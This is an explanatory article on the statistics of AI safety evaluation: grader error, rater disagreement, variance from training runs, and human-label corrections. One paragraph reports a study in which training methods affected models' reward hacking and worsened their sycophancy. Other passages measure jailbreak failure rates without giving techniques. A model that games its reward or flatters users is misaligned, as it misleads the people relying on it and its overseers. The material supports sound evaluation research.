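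Taking a majority vote treats the minority as wrong. Suppose 45% of raters judge a model's response unsafe without an intervention, and 10% judge its response unsafe with the intervention. The majority verdict is "safe" both times, so the comparison records no change, although the share of raters who object fell by 35 percentage points. A smaller drop, from 55% to 45%, would count as a failure prevented. If researchers care about how many people object, they should compare the average share of raters who flag each response.

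The choice of raters also limits the conclusion. Only people in the United States rated the 350 conversations, so the ratings can't show what people in India would consider unsafe. A second DICES set, of 990 conversations, has raters from both countries. Agreement varied even within the United States. Latine raters, for example, agreed with one another more than members of other ethnic groups did, but each group had only 13 to 25 members after the careless raters were removed. The experts' labels are instead evidence of whether the responses meet the company's standards, since the same experts define the guidelines that its raters follow.

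### More responses or more raters?

A team that can afford 5,000 human ratings could collect one rating for each of 5,000 responses, or 50 ratings for each of 100. Studies of this choice seem to disagree. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used seven datasets, reports that for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer ratings on each of more items.

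Much of the conflict may arise because the studies measure different things. For estimating an average score, rating a new response usually helps more than rating an old one again, and adding a new prompt usually helps more than collecting another response to an old one. But measuring how divided people are about each response requires more than one rating per response.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated two models that try to reproduce human ratings, as an automated grader might. One matched the human raters, and the other had 30% of its ratings randomly altered. On conversations from the DICES dataset, 1,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart by how closely they reproduced the spread of human opinion, and the best division was 100 ratings for each of ten conversations. Telling them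 apart by how often they matched the majority verdict required 5,000 ratings, with 40 for each of 125 conversations. But on a collection of social media comments, one rating per comment worked best for the majority verdict.

A comparison of average failure rates is closer to the case where collecting more responses is better than collecting more ratings per response. Many raters per response are more useful to a team choosing an automated grader to reflect divided public opinion. The simulations provide little evidence about small differences between models, though, because one model was much worse than the other.

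Pandita and colleagues also found that earlier calculations had been too optimistic because they treated every rating as coming from a different person. The same people actually rate many items, so one unusually strict rater affects every item they rate. With 5,000 ratings of the DICES conversations, accounting for this raised the p-value for the majority-verdict comparison from 0.019 to 0.045. For the social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, it raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

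Stanford AIMS Lab warns that adding items doesn't help if rater disagreement is the problem. In a comparison of two arms, a rater's general strictness largely cancels if the rater scores both, so each rater should score responses from both arms, in random order and without knowing which arm they came from. Disagreement about how much the intervention helps doesn't cancel, and only more raters can reduce its effect.

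### Averaging several graders

If graders make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by the number of graders. When one score has a reliability of ρ, the average of k scores has a reliability of

kρ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.91. The formula also explains the KR-20 in Zhu's data. The average correlation between two checklist points was only 0.098, but the formula gives a reliability of 0.52 for the total of ten points.

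The Spearman-Brown formula overestimates the reliability of averaged scores when graders make the same mistakes, because it counts shared errors as real differences between responses. Suppose real differences account for 30% of the variance in each grader's scores, errors shared by all the graders account for 20%, and independent errors account for the other 50%. Any two graders' scores then have a correlation of 0.5, so the formula predicts a reliability of 0.75 for the average of three graders. But real differences account for only 45% of the variance in that average, and even with unlimited graders the share would not exceed 60%.

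Shared errors have the same effect on majority votes. In the running example, each grader is wrong about 10% of responses. The table gives the number of responses per arm needed for 80% power when the errors are independent, half shared, and all shared. In the half-shared case, every grader is wrong about the same 5% of responses and makes independent errors on the rest.

| Votes per response | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
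|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 620 | 870 | 1,300 |
| Unlimited | 430 | 800 | 1,300 |

Even with independent errors, using three votes per response halves the number of responses needed per arm but raises the number of gradings from about 1,300 to 1,870. This is worthwhile only if a response costs much more than a grading.

Automated graders seem to share many errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) formed juries by asking the same model several times to judge a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead graders. The correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes contain about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, by the same arithmetic as for families of similar prompts.

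Yang and colleagues found that juries combining different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Choosing a better grader made much more difference than mixing models. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) with the 4-billion version raised accuracy on these pairs from 46% to 62%. The best single model tested, GLM-5.1, reached 90%.

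Majority votes by large panels of different models can still often be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and found that the majority vote was wrong on between 19% and 37% of items. Some of the benchmarks use human preferences as the correct answer, so part of that error may reflect inconsistent human labels. But on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, a panel of 17 models was wrong 23% of the time.

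Ba and colleagues suggest that models may agree for the same wrong reason because they have similar training data, writing norms and safety training. Neither these benchmarks nor the one Yang and colleagues used for their juries is mainly about safety, so the amount of shared error could differ in safety grading. A team can measure it by having people label a random sample of responses, including some on which all the graders agree. If people review only the disputed responses, they will miss the mistakes that every grader makes.

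## Which errors remain however many prompts are added?

Adding prompts averages out only the errors that vary from prompt to prompt. It does not remove a mistake that every grader makes, and neither does adding more graders' votes. If a team uses one grader, one set of grading instructions and one trained model in each arm, anything peculiar to those choices affects every score in the study.

### A separate count for each source

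A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one source. The method for estimating components comes from educational testing, where it is called generalizability theory, and its main rule is that each component is divided by the number of its own units. For a difference between two arms that share prompts and graders, this gives

variance of the difference = prompt variance ÷ P + grader variance ÷ G + wording variance ÷ W + run variance ÷ R + mixed terms

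P is the number of prompts, G the number of graders, W the number of wordings of the grading instructions, and R the number of training runs in each arm. The prompt variance measures how much the intervention's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The grader variance measures how much the recorded difference between the arms would vary from grader to grader if each scored unlimited responses, and the wording variance is the same quantity across wordings of the instructions. The run variance is the variance between models trained in the same way, summed over both arms.

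Each mixed term covers a combination of sources and is divided by the product of their counts. For example, the term for graders' disagreement about particular prompts is divided by P × G. Response noise is also a mixed term, since every new prompt brings new responses.

As the number of prompts P grows, the prompt variance and every mixed term that involves prompts shrink towards zero, while the other terms stay the same. If the measured difference between interventions varies across graders with a standard deviation of 1 point, a study with a single grader has a standard error of at least 1 point and a minimum detectable effect of at least 2.8 points, even with unlimited prompts.

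### How much of a safety score depends on the grader?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these components for an automated safety test. Messing collected 141 usable responses from four models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models graded each response as safe or unsafe, eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

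The grader panel accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from graders reacting differently to the same change of wording. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%. More responses would reduce the variance from disagreements about particular responses, but not the variance from the panel or from graders' different reactions to wording, so even an unlimited number of responses would lower the standard error by at most a quarter.

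These are shares of the variance of an average, and the shares for single verdicts are quite different. An April version of Messing's paper reported that disagreement about particular responses made up 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts, which is a different quantity from the 43.8% above. Averaging over 141 responses and three graders divides the variance from that disagreement by 423, but divides the panel's component, which comes from differences in overall strictness, only by 3. Differences in strictness that are barely noticeable in single verdicts can therefore make up most of the error in the average.

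The 43.8% is a rough estimate because it is based on three graders. If graders' strictness is normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three graders has a 95% confidence interval of about half to six times the estimate.

Most published intervals leave these components out. In Messing's safety test and in a separate task of rating political ideology, the usual standard errors, calculated from one grader with one set of instructions, were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large.

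Collecting more data makes such intervals less trustworthy. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Three automated graders judged every comparison under five wordings, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the right answer. The usual 95% intervals from a single combination contained the right answer about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the average for that one grader and wording, which differed slightly from the average over all fifteen.

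Messing projects that three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, compared with one grader and one wording. This takes nine times as many gradings, but grading 141 responses would still cost only about 30 cents at the prices Messing paid. Using all five wordings and repeating every grading eight times would raise the cost to 120 times the original and cut the standard error by only another 3%, because repeated gradings by the same grader mostly reproduce its strictness.

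### What cancels when the same graders score both arms?

Messing's shares describe the level of one safety score. They apply directly to a claim such as "this model gives unsafe answers less than 5% of the time". In a comparison, much of the same variance may disappear, because a grader's general strictness largely cancels. The three graders in this table score the responses of the running example:

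| Grader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Recorded rate without the intervention | Recorded rate with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| B | 95% | 15% | 23% | 19% | 4 points |
| C | 70% | 10% | 16% | 13% | 3 points |

Grader B records rates 5 points higher than grader A in both arms, so subtracting one arm's rate from the other removes the offset entirely. Grader C misses more failures, which lowers the recorded rate most in the arm without the intervention, because that arm has more failures to miss. The difference between the arms therefore shrinks too. Statisticians call this a grader-by-arm interaction, and subtraction does not remove it. The interaction can be much larger if a grader's error rates differ between the arms.

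The graders' offset cancels only if the same graders score both arms. If a team compares its own failure rate with one from someone else's paper, scored by a different grader, the difference still contains all of the error from the grading panel.

Messing's analysis does not separate the interaction between the model being tested and the grader, so it can't show how much of the 43.8% would remain in a comparison. Anand (2026) measured that interaction in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, though for general quality rather than safety. Nine automated graders scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each in three setups) from 0 to 5. With one grader and unlimited questions, the difference between two systems would still have to be 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the set of questions, to be statistically significant. Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers and converted them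 to the same scale. Their median was 0.28 points.

The problem was smaller with Anand's six current graders than with all nine, which included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. It almost vanished when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each answer separately. In that format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so graders need to see each pair in both orders. The systems Anand compared were more varied than one model with and without an intervention, so the interaction may well be smaller in that kind of comparison.

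Such interactions arise with harnesses as well as graders. A harness is the software through which a model acts. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, using results for 17 models in six harnesses. Some models did better in one harness and some in another. This interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points after allowing for the overall performance of each model and harness. If two models are compared in a single harness, the difference between their scores therefore has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate of their difference across harnesses in general, however many tasks they attempt. The same problem arises if researchers test an intervention meant for agents in only one harness.

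Because a grader's offsets cancel in a before-and-after comparison, a study of this kind can find that its grader adds little noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes 2% to 16% of the variability to its classifier. Kaplan had the same classifier score the same replies twice, which measures how often its scores disagree but not whether another classifier would have produced the same before-and-after difference.

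In a pilot by Zhu, a grader gave 20 responses exactly the same scores on two occasions, which produced a perfect but uninformative reliability coefficient of 1.000. Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instructions, because a grader that is perfectly consistent under each wording may still give different scores under different wordings. Anand's graders also looked perfectly consistent at first, because the service that relayed requests to them had stored their earlier answers and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated gradings.

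### One trained model is a sample of one

Training depends partly on a random seed, which sets, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training examples, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. This variation is irrelevant to a company deciding whether to release a particular model, because the company needs to know how that model behaves. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, similarly treats a deployed system as one frozen result of its training procedure. But a claim that one training method produces safer models than another is about the procedure, so each training run counts as a single observation.

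If models trained in the same way have failure rates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two arms with one run each has a run variance of 2² + 2² = 8. With R runs per arm, the standard error of the difference can't fall below √(8 ÷ R), which is 2.8 points with one run per arm and 1.3 with five. If one arm is an existing model that nobody retrains, only the other arm adds run variance, so the limit with one run is 2 points.

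The table shows the standard error in the running example with a perfect grader, if every model answers each prompt once and the variances of prompts and responses are the same as before (0.0275 and 0.06):

| Training runs per arm | 275 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
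| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Detecting the example's 5-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of no more than about 1.8 points. A team with five runs per arm can achieve this with 275 prompts, but no number of prompts is enough with only one run per arm. With so few runs, a careful test also has to allow for uncertainty about the run-to-run variation. A team that estimates this variation from its own runs needs at least four per arm to detect a 5-point difference, even with unlimited prompts.

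A team that trains one model per arm and calculates its interval from the prompts alone will be overconfident about the method, and more so as the test grows:

| Prompts | Standard error from prompts and responses alone | Standard error including training runs | How often the 95% interval contains the method's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 84% |
| 275 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 70% |
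| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 16% |

If two training methods were equally good, about half of all studies with 1,000 prompts would report a significant difference between them. The two models tested would really differ, but only because of random variation between training runs.

A study that trains several models per arm still has to account for variation between prompts if it makes claims about new ones. Suppose a researcher computes one failure rate per run and compares five rates with five others in a t-test. The test accounts for variation between runs, but if all ten models answered the same prompts, the result applies only to those prompts.

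### How much do training runs vary?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers started with language models that others had pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three runs per recipe. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests that used jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round refusals).

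The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the examples in safety training for 19%. Judging a recipe by a single model would give a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Comparisons that used one model per recipe ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the standard error fell to 1.99 points.

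Researchers comparing two safety-training methods usually apply both to the same pretrained model, so the model's general tendency to refuse cancels out, as a grader's offset does. If the shares above hold on the scale of the recorded rates, the remaining standard deviation, from the safety training itself, is about 2.1 points, close to the 2 points assumed in the tables. However, one method may suit a particular pretrained model better than the other, and researchers can't detect this by repeating the safety training on that same model. Chang and colleagues' models had only 1 billion parameters, and their estimates of the three shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 19% share runs from 11% to 37%), so the figure for a large commercial model could be quite different.

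In other measurements, the difference between training runs with different seeds ranges from almost nothing to 9 points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds in each setting. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of that range reflects randomness in the responses, which alone would typically spread five results over as much as 4 or 5 points. Kaplan trained two models on entirely harmful advice with different seeds, and their shifts on a test of self-interested behaviour were 12.1 and 12.4 points.

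Variation between seeds also depends on the metric. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes at several stages of training. The rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests never differed by more than 2.3 points between seeds, but the refusal rate for harmless requests on one test differed by up to 8 points. A team could therefore have enough runs to show that its method reduces harm but too few to show that it doesn't make the model refuse too much.

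In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defence against harmful fine-tuning differed by 8 points on one measure of harm, which is as large as several of the differences between defences. The two runs' refusal rates differed by 20 points, but with only ten test prompts, that is a difference of two responses. Response noise could easily explain that gap, so a larger set of prompts is needed before drawing any conclusion about training runs.

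Sometimes the variation is large enough to obscure the direction of an effect. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, applying them to models that already had a known fault. Their 602 training runs used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and one for the largest models. The standard deviations of the effects were often larger than the averages, so Africa and Mani reported how often each method reduced the fault. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. Every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. The runs cover several models as well as several seeds, so the spread isn't due only to chance in training.

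Retraining is expensive, so many researchers train one model and test it thoroughly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites this expense as its reason for relying mostly on single models. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a safety-training method, drew five sets of responses from the same trained model and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. Drawing new responses measures sampling noise, which may be smaller than the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about safety, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data with one run each, and states that its intervals leave out the variation between runs. A study of that breadth can still reveal a pattern that recurs across many combinations,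 but it gives weak evidence about any one of them.

System prompts and filters often need no training run, but similar limits apply. Showing that one system prompt reduces sycophancy doesn't establish that asking for accuracy does so in general, because another wording of the same request might work better or worse. The sample size for the general claim is the number of wordings tested, which is one in most studies.

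### When new prompts are not new evidence

Even prompt noise may stop shrinking if the prompts come from a fixed number of sources, such as templates or underlying requests. With S sources and m prompts from each, the design effect given earlier implies that an average has

variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m] ÷ S

where σ² is the variance of the scores and ρ is, as before, the correlation within a source. Raising m reduces only the second term in the brackets. In Qiu's mathematics problems made from templates, ρ was 0.74. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation of a model's score by only about 2%, while doubling the number of templates would lower it by 29%.

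In the running example, difference scores for different wordings of the same request have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, so a comparison needs at least 83 different requests for 80% power, however many wordings of each it uses. With only 30 requests, the standard error would be 3 points even if a language model produced a thousand wordings of each.

Some sources matter more than others. For the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 software projects, the typical ρ was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

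A team also has to decide which groupings count as sources. Qiu divided another set of mathematics problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and drew each test from 12 of them. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score 58% of the time, but 99% of the time when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. A safety team can likewise fix the share of prompts from each category of harm, and count the separate requests within the categories as its sources.

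Estimating all these components beforehand may not require a new experiment. Qiu predicted the precision of tests on SWE-bench Verified from the published results of earlier systems, and results from three systems predicted it nearly as well as results from twenty. Qiu warns that ρ varies by model, and a safety team would need to estimate it from difference scores, which published results rarely include. The team could get these from its own earlier comparisons if it kept the score for every prompt, grader and training run instead of only the averages.

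## What if the grader errs more on one intervention than on the other?

An intervention can change how a model writes as well as how often it fails. If the grader reacts to the writing, its error rates will differ between the arms. Statisticians call this differential error, and it can make the grader record an improvement that never happened.

Suppose an intervention prevents no failures, so the model in the running example fails on 10% of prompts in both arms. But the intervention makes acceptable responses plainer, and the grader wrongly flags 8% of them instead of 10%. It still catches 90% of the failures. It therefore flags 9% + 9% = 18% of responses without the intervention and 9% + 7.2% = 16.2% with it. The 1.8-point drop comes entirely from the grader wrongly flagging fewer acceptable responses.

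A small study would probably miss this drop, but a large one would almost certainly find it:

| Responses per arm | Typical 95% interval for the drop | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8.6 to 12.2 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 to 5.1 | 19% |
| 6,900 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 1.1 to 2.5 | Almost 100% |

In general, the recorded difference has three parts:

recorded difference = J × true difference + change in TPR × p + change in FPR × (1 − p)

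J is TPR − FPR in the arm without the intervention, and p is the true failure rate with the intervention. Each change is the grader's TPR or FPR without the intervention minus the same rate with it. In the example, the first two parts are zero and the third is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points.

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so even a small change in the grader's false positive rate (FPR) shifts the recorded failure rate by almost the same amount. The earlier intervention lowers the true failure rate from 0.9% to 0.4%. With a grader that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the recorded rate falls by 0.44 percentage points. If another intervention prevented no failures but lowered the FPR from 2% to 1.5%, the recorded rate would fall by 0.50 points.

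An intervention can also make failures harder to spot. Suppose the model in the running example still fails on 10% of prompts, but the grader catches only 45% of the failures instead of 90% because they are subtler. The recorded rate drops from 18% to 13.5%, slightly below the 14% it would reach if the intervention had prevented half the failures.

Differential error can also hide a real benefit. If the intervention halves the failure rate from 10% to 5% but raises the grader's false positive rate from 10% to about 14%, the recorded failure rate stays at 18%.

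### When do a grader's biases cancel?

A constant offset in the grader's scores cancels when researchers subtract one arm's rate from the other's, and error rates that are equal in both arms can't create a false difference. But using the same grader with the same instructions doesn't guarantee equal errors, because the responses differ between arms.

A grader's overall error rates can change even if it treats each kind of response the same way as before. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of short refusals and 30% of careful discussions of a dangerous subject. If a fifth of the acceptable responses are careful discussions and the rest are short refusals, its overall FPR is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If the intervention makes the model give more short refusals, so that only 12% of acceptable responses are careful discussions, the FPR falls to 8%. This is enough to produce the false improvement above.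 Giving both arms the same prompts wouldn't prevent it, because pairing removes the prompt's effect on the grader but not the response's effect.

Filters carry a similar risk. A filter that blocks whatever a classifier rates as harmful will also block some harmless responses. The grader might have wrongly flagged those same responses, especially if the filter and the grader are similar models. If a filter replaced half of the wrongly flagged responses with a standard refusal but stopped no real failures, the recorded rate in the running example would still fall by 4.5 points.

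*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a small difference in error rates can reverse the sign of an effect. The paper covers which product changes a company can release without a live trial, and its grader looks for good responses instead of failures. The grader passes 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. A product change raises the true share of good responses from 63% to 65%, but the grader passes only 87% of the good ones after the change. The recorded pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, so a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

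Schultzberg also shows that differential error can't shift the measured effect by more than the larger of the two changes in the grader's error rates. If an intervention does nothing, a recorded drop of 4 points therefore requires the TPR or the FPR to change by at least 4 points. That could happen if the intervention changes the model's style, but differential error is much less likely to explain the 24-point drop in GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate under an accuracy prompt.

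### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail on 50% of attacks and the grader is right about 80% of each system's responses. It still records a failure rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
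| Acceptable responses that it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader has the same accuracy and the same J (0.6) on both systems, but more of its mistakes on the second are false alarms. This produces a measured gap of 14 points between two equally safe systems, and a study with only 200 responses per system would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Researchers therefore have to compare the TPR and the FPR separately between the two systems.

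Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real data in which grading errors reversed the order of two models. Two language models graded the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions, and Fiedler compared the verdicts with the correct answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen with one grader and 11.5 points lower with the other. In mathematics, Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate, but it scored 4.6 and 3.8 points lower. The 95% intervals for all four graded differences excluded zero.

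The biology graders were poor at judging Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, and a safety team would probably notice errors on that scale. Two different models may also differ more in style than one model does before and after an intervention. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss, because the graders were moderately good at mathematics and Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the two models.

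### How uneven are safety graders?

Chouldechova and colleagues collected examples of differential error from published safety tests. In one test, two graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but this mistake was rare with other models. In another, recorded attack success fell as responses got longer, which may reflect grader error. Some attacks make a model produce nonsense or invented content, which graders then count as a success. Graders may also favour text from their own model family. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists other grader preferences, for longer outputs and for particular styles or keywords.

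The largest check against human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn and colleagues. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four attack methods. A first grader screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. The labellers judged 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so fewer than a quarter of these flags were right. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong categories, but its counts agree with its description of the scores, which become rarer as they become more severe.)

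Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on a subset of 2,746 labelled responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack. They report the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the model that wrote the responses. For direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

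Changing the threshold at which a grader calls a response harmful would not have helped much. On Llama's responses, one of the four graders had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a harmless one. That chance is the same whatever the threshold.

The labelled responses behind these figures had all been flagged by another grader. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any grader gets right, and left many harmless responses that one grader had wrongly flagged and a similar one would probably flag too. This selection can greatly lower even a good grader's measured accuracy, so the figures don't mean that safety graders are right only half the time on ordinary responses.

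Suppose the running example's grader screens 1,000 responses produced without the intervention and flags 90 failures and 90 acceptable responses. A second grader with the same error rates wrongly flags 72 of those 90 acceptable responses, but only 18 of the other 810. It grades 90% of all 1,000 responses correctly. On the 180 that the first grader flagged, it catches 81 failures and passes 18 acceptable responses, which is 55% accuracy. A grader can therefore score near chance on responses selected this way and still be 90% accurate overall. HarmBench's classifier, for example, caught 97% of harmful responses in Gao's data, which no other grader had screened.

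The grader's errors also varied with the model and the attack, which matters more for a comparison. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's recorded success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people judged harmful. In one case, the attack with the highest recorded rate had the lowest rate after this adjustment. That attack made many attempts at each request and counted the request as a success if the grader flagged any response, which gave the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model never fails and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of its responses, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one flag, assuming independent errors. If an intervention lowered that error rate to 0.05%, the chance would fall to 39%. The recorded success rate would drop by 24 points even though the model had no failures to prevent.

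The graders also made many of the same mistakes. On responses that the other three graders all got wrong, one grader's accuracy dropped from 59% to 30%, and another's from 54% to 17%. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have changed. On some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so a majority vote would not have removed the bias. The screening probably increased this overlap, since it selected responses that graders find hard.

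Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing models on the 41 requests whose responses were easiest to judge, for which average accuracy was 70%. That figure is probably too high because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Testing only on these requests also limits the conclusion to harms that graders recognise easily. Schwinn and colleagues did not study interventions that make models safer, but they warn that some defences could cause more grader errors. One well-known defence trains a model to produce meaningless text when it is about to say something unsafe.

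### Correcting each arm with human labels

To correct for differential error, a team needs people to label some responses from each arm. One method is to estimate the grader's error rates separately in each arm and apply the correction given earlier:

true failure rate = (recorded rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example where the intervention does nothing, this gives (18 − 10) ÷ 0.80 = 10% without the intervention and (16.2 − 8) ÷ 0.82 = 10% with it, so the false improvement disappears.

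A team might save money by estimating the error rates in one arm and using them for both. If it used the rates from the arm without the intervention, it would get (16.2 − 10) ÷ 0.80 = 7.75% for the other arm, and the correction would enlarge the false improvement from 1.8 points to 2.25. In Fiedler's biology data, the same shortcut moved one grader's estimate from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33.0. Estimating error rates separately for each model gave −0.2, which removed the confident error in direction, but the interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to help choose a model.

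Prediction-powered inference needs no division by J. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, it takes the grader's average over all the responses and adds the average gap between human and grader on the labelled ones:

corrected rate = grader's rate + average of (human label − grader's verdict)

Suppose the team has 6,900 graded responses in each arm. It draws another 500 at random from each, and both people and the grader score them. The expected results are:

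| | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's rate on the 6,900 responses | 18% | 16.2% |
| Failures that people find among the 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Responses that the grader flags among the 500 | 90 | 81 |
| Average gap, human minus grader | −8 points | −6.2 points |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The correction has a cost in precision, because each average gap comes from only 500 responses. The variance of a corrected rate is

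variance of the grader's verdicts ÷ 6,900 + variance of the gaps ÷ 500

Without the intervention, the variance is 0.148 ÷ 6,900 + 0.094 ÷ 500, which gives a standard error of 1.44 points. With the intervention, the standard error is 1.33 points. The standard error of the difference between the arms is therefore √(1.44² + 1.33²) = 1.96 points, compared with 0.64 before the correction. The 95% interval was 0.5 to 3.1 points before the correction and is −3.8 to 3.8 points after it. The labelled responses account for about nine-tenths of the variance, so running the grader on more responses would barely narrow the interval.

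The team could have ignored the grader and simply compared the human labels. The next table shows what it could get from 500 labels per arm by different methods:

| Method | Estimated difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 1.8 points | 0.6 | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.9 | −3.7 to 3.7 |
| Error rates estimated in each arm | 0 | 2.4 | −4.7 to 4.7 |
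| Grader's rate plus average gap | 0 | 2.0 | −3.8 to 3.8 |
| The same with the grader given less weight | 0 | 1.5 | −2.9 to 2.9 |
| Labels split between flagged and unflagged responses | 0 | 1.2 | −2.3 to 2.3 |

The two simplest corrections are less precise than the human labels alone. The first uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and doesn't use the failure rate people found directly, which was 50 in a random sample of 500. The second adds the average gap between the human labels and the grader's. This doesn't improve precision because this grader makes about as many errors as there are failures, so the gaps vary about as much as the labels do.

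A refinement called PPI++ solves this problem by weighting the grader's verdicts according to how well they predict the human labels. Here the weight is about a half. If the grader is worthless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels. In Fiedler's mathematics data, this method gave estimates close to zero, with intervals that contained the true difference. In the biology data, its estimates had the right sign but were too large, and most of its intervals missed the true difference.

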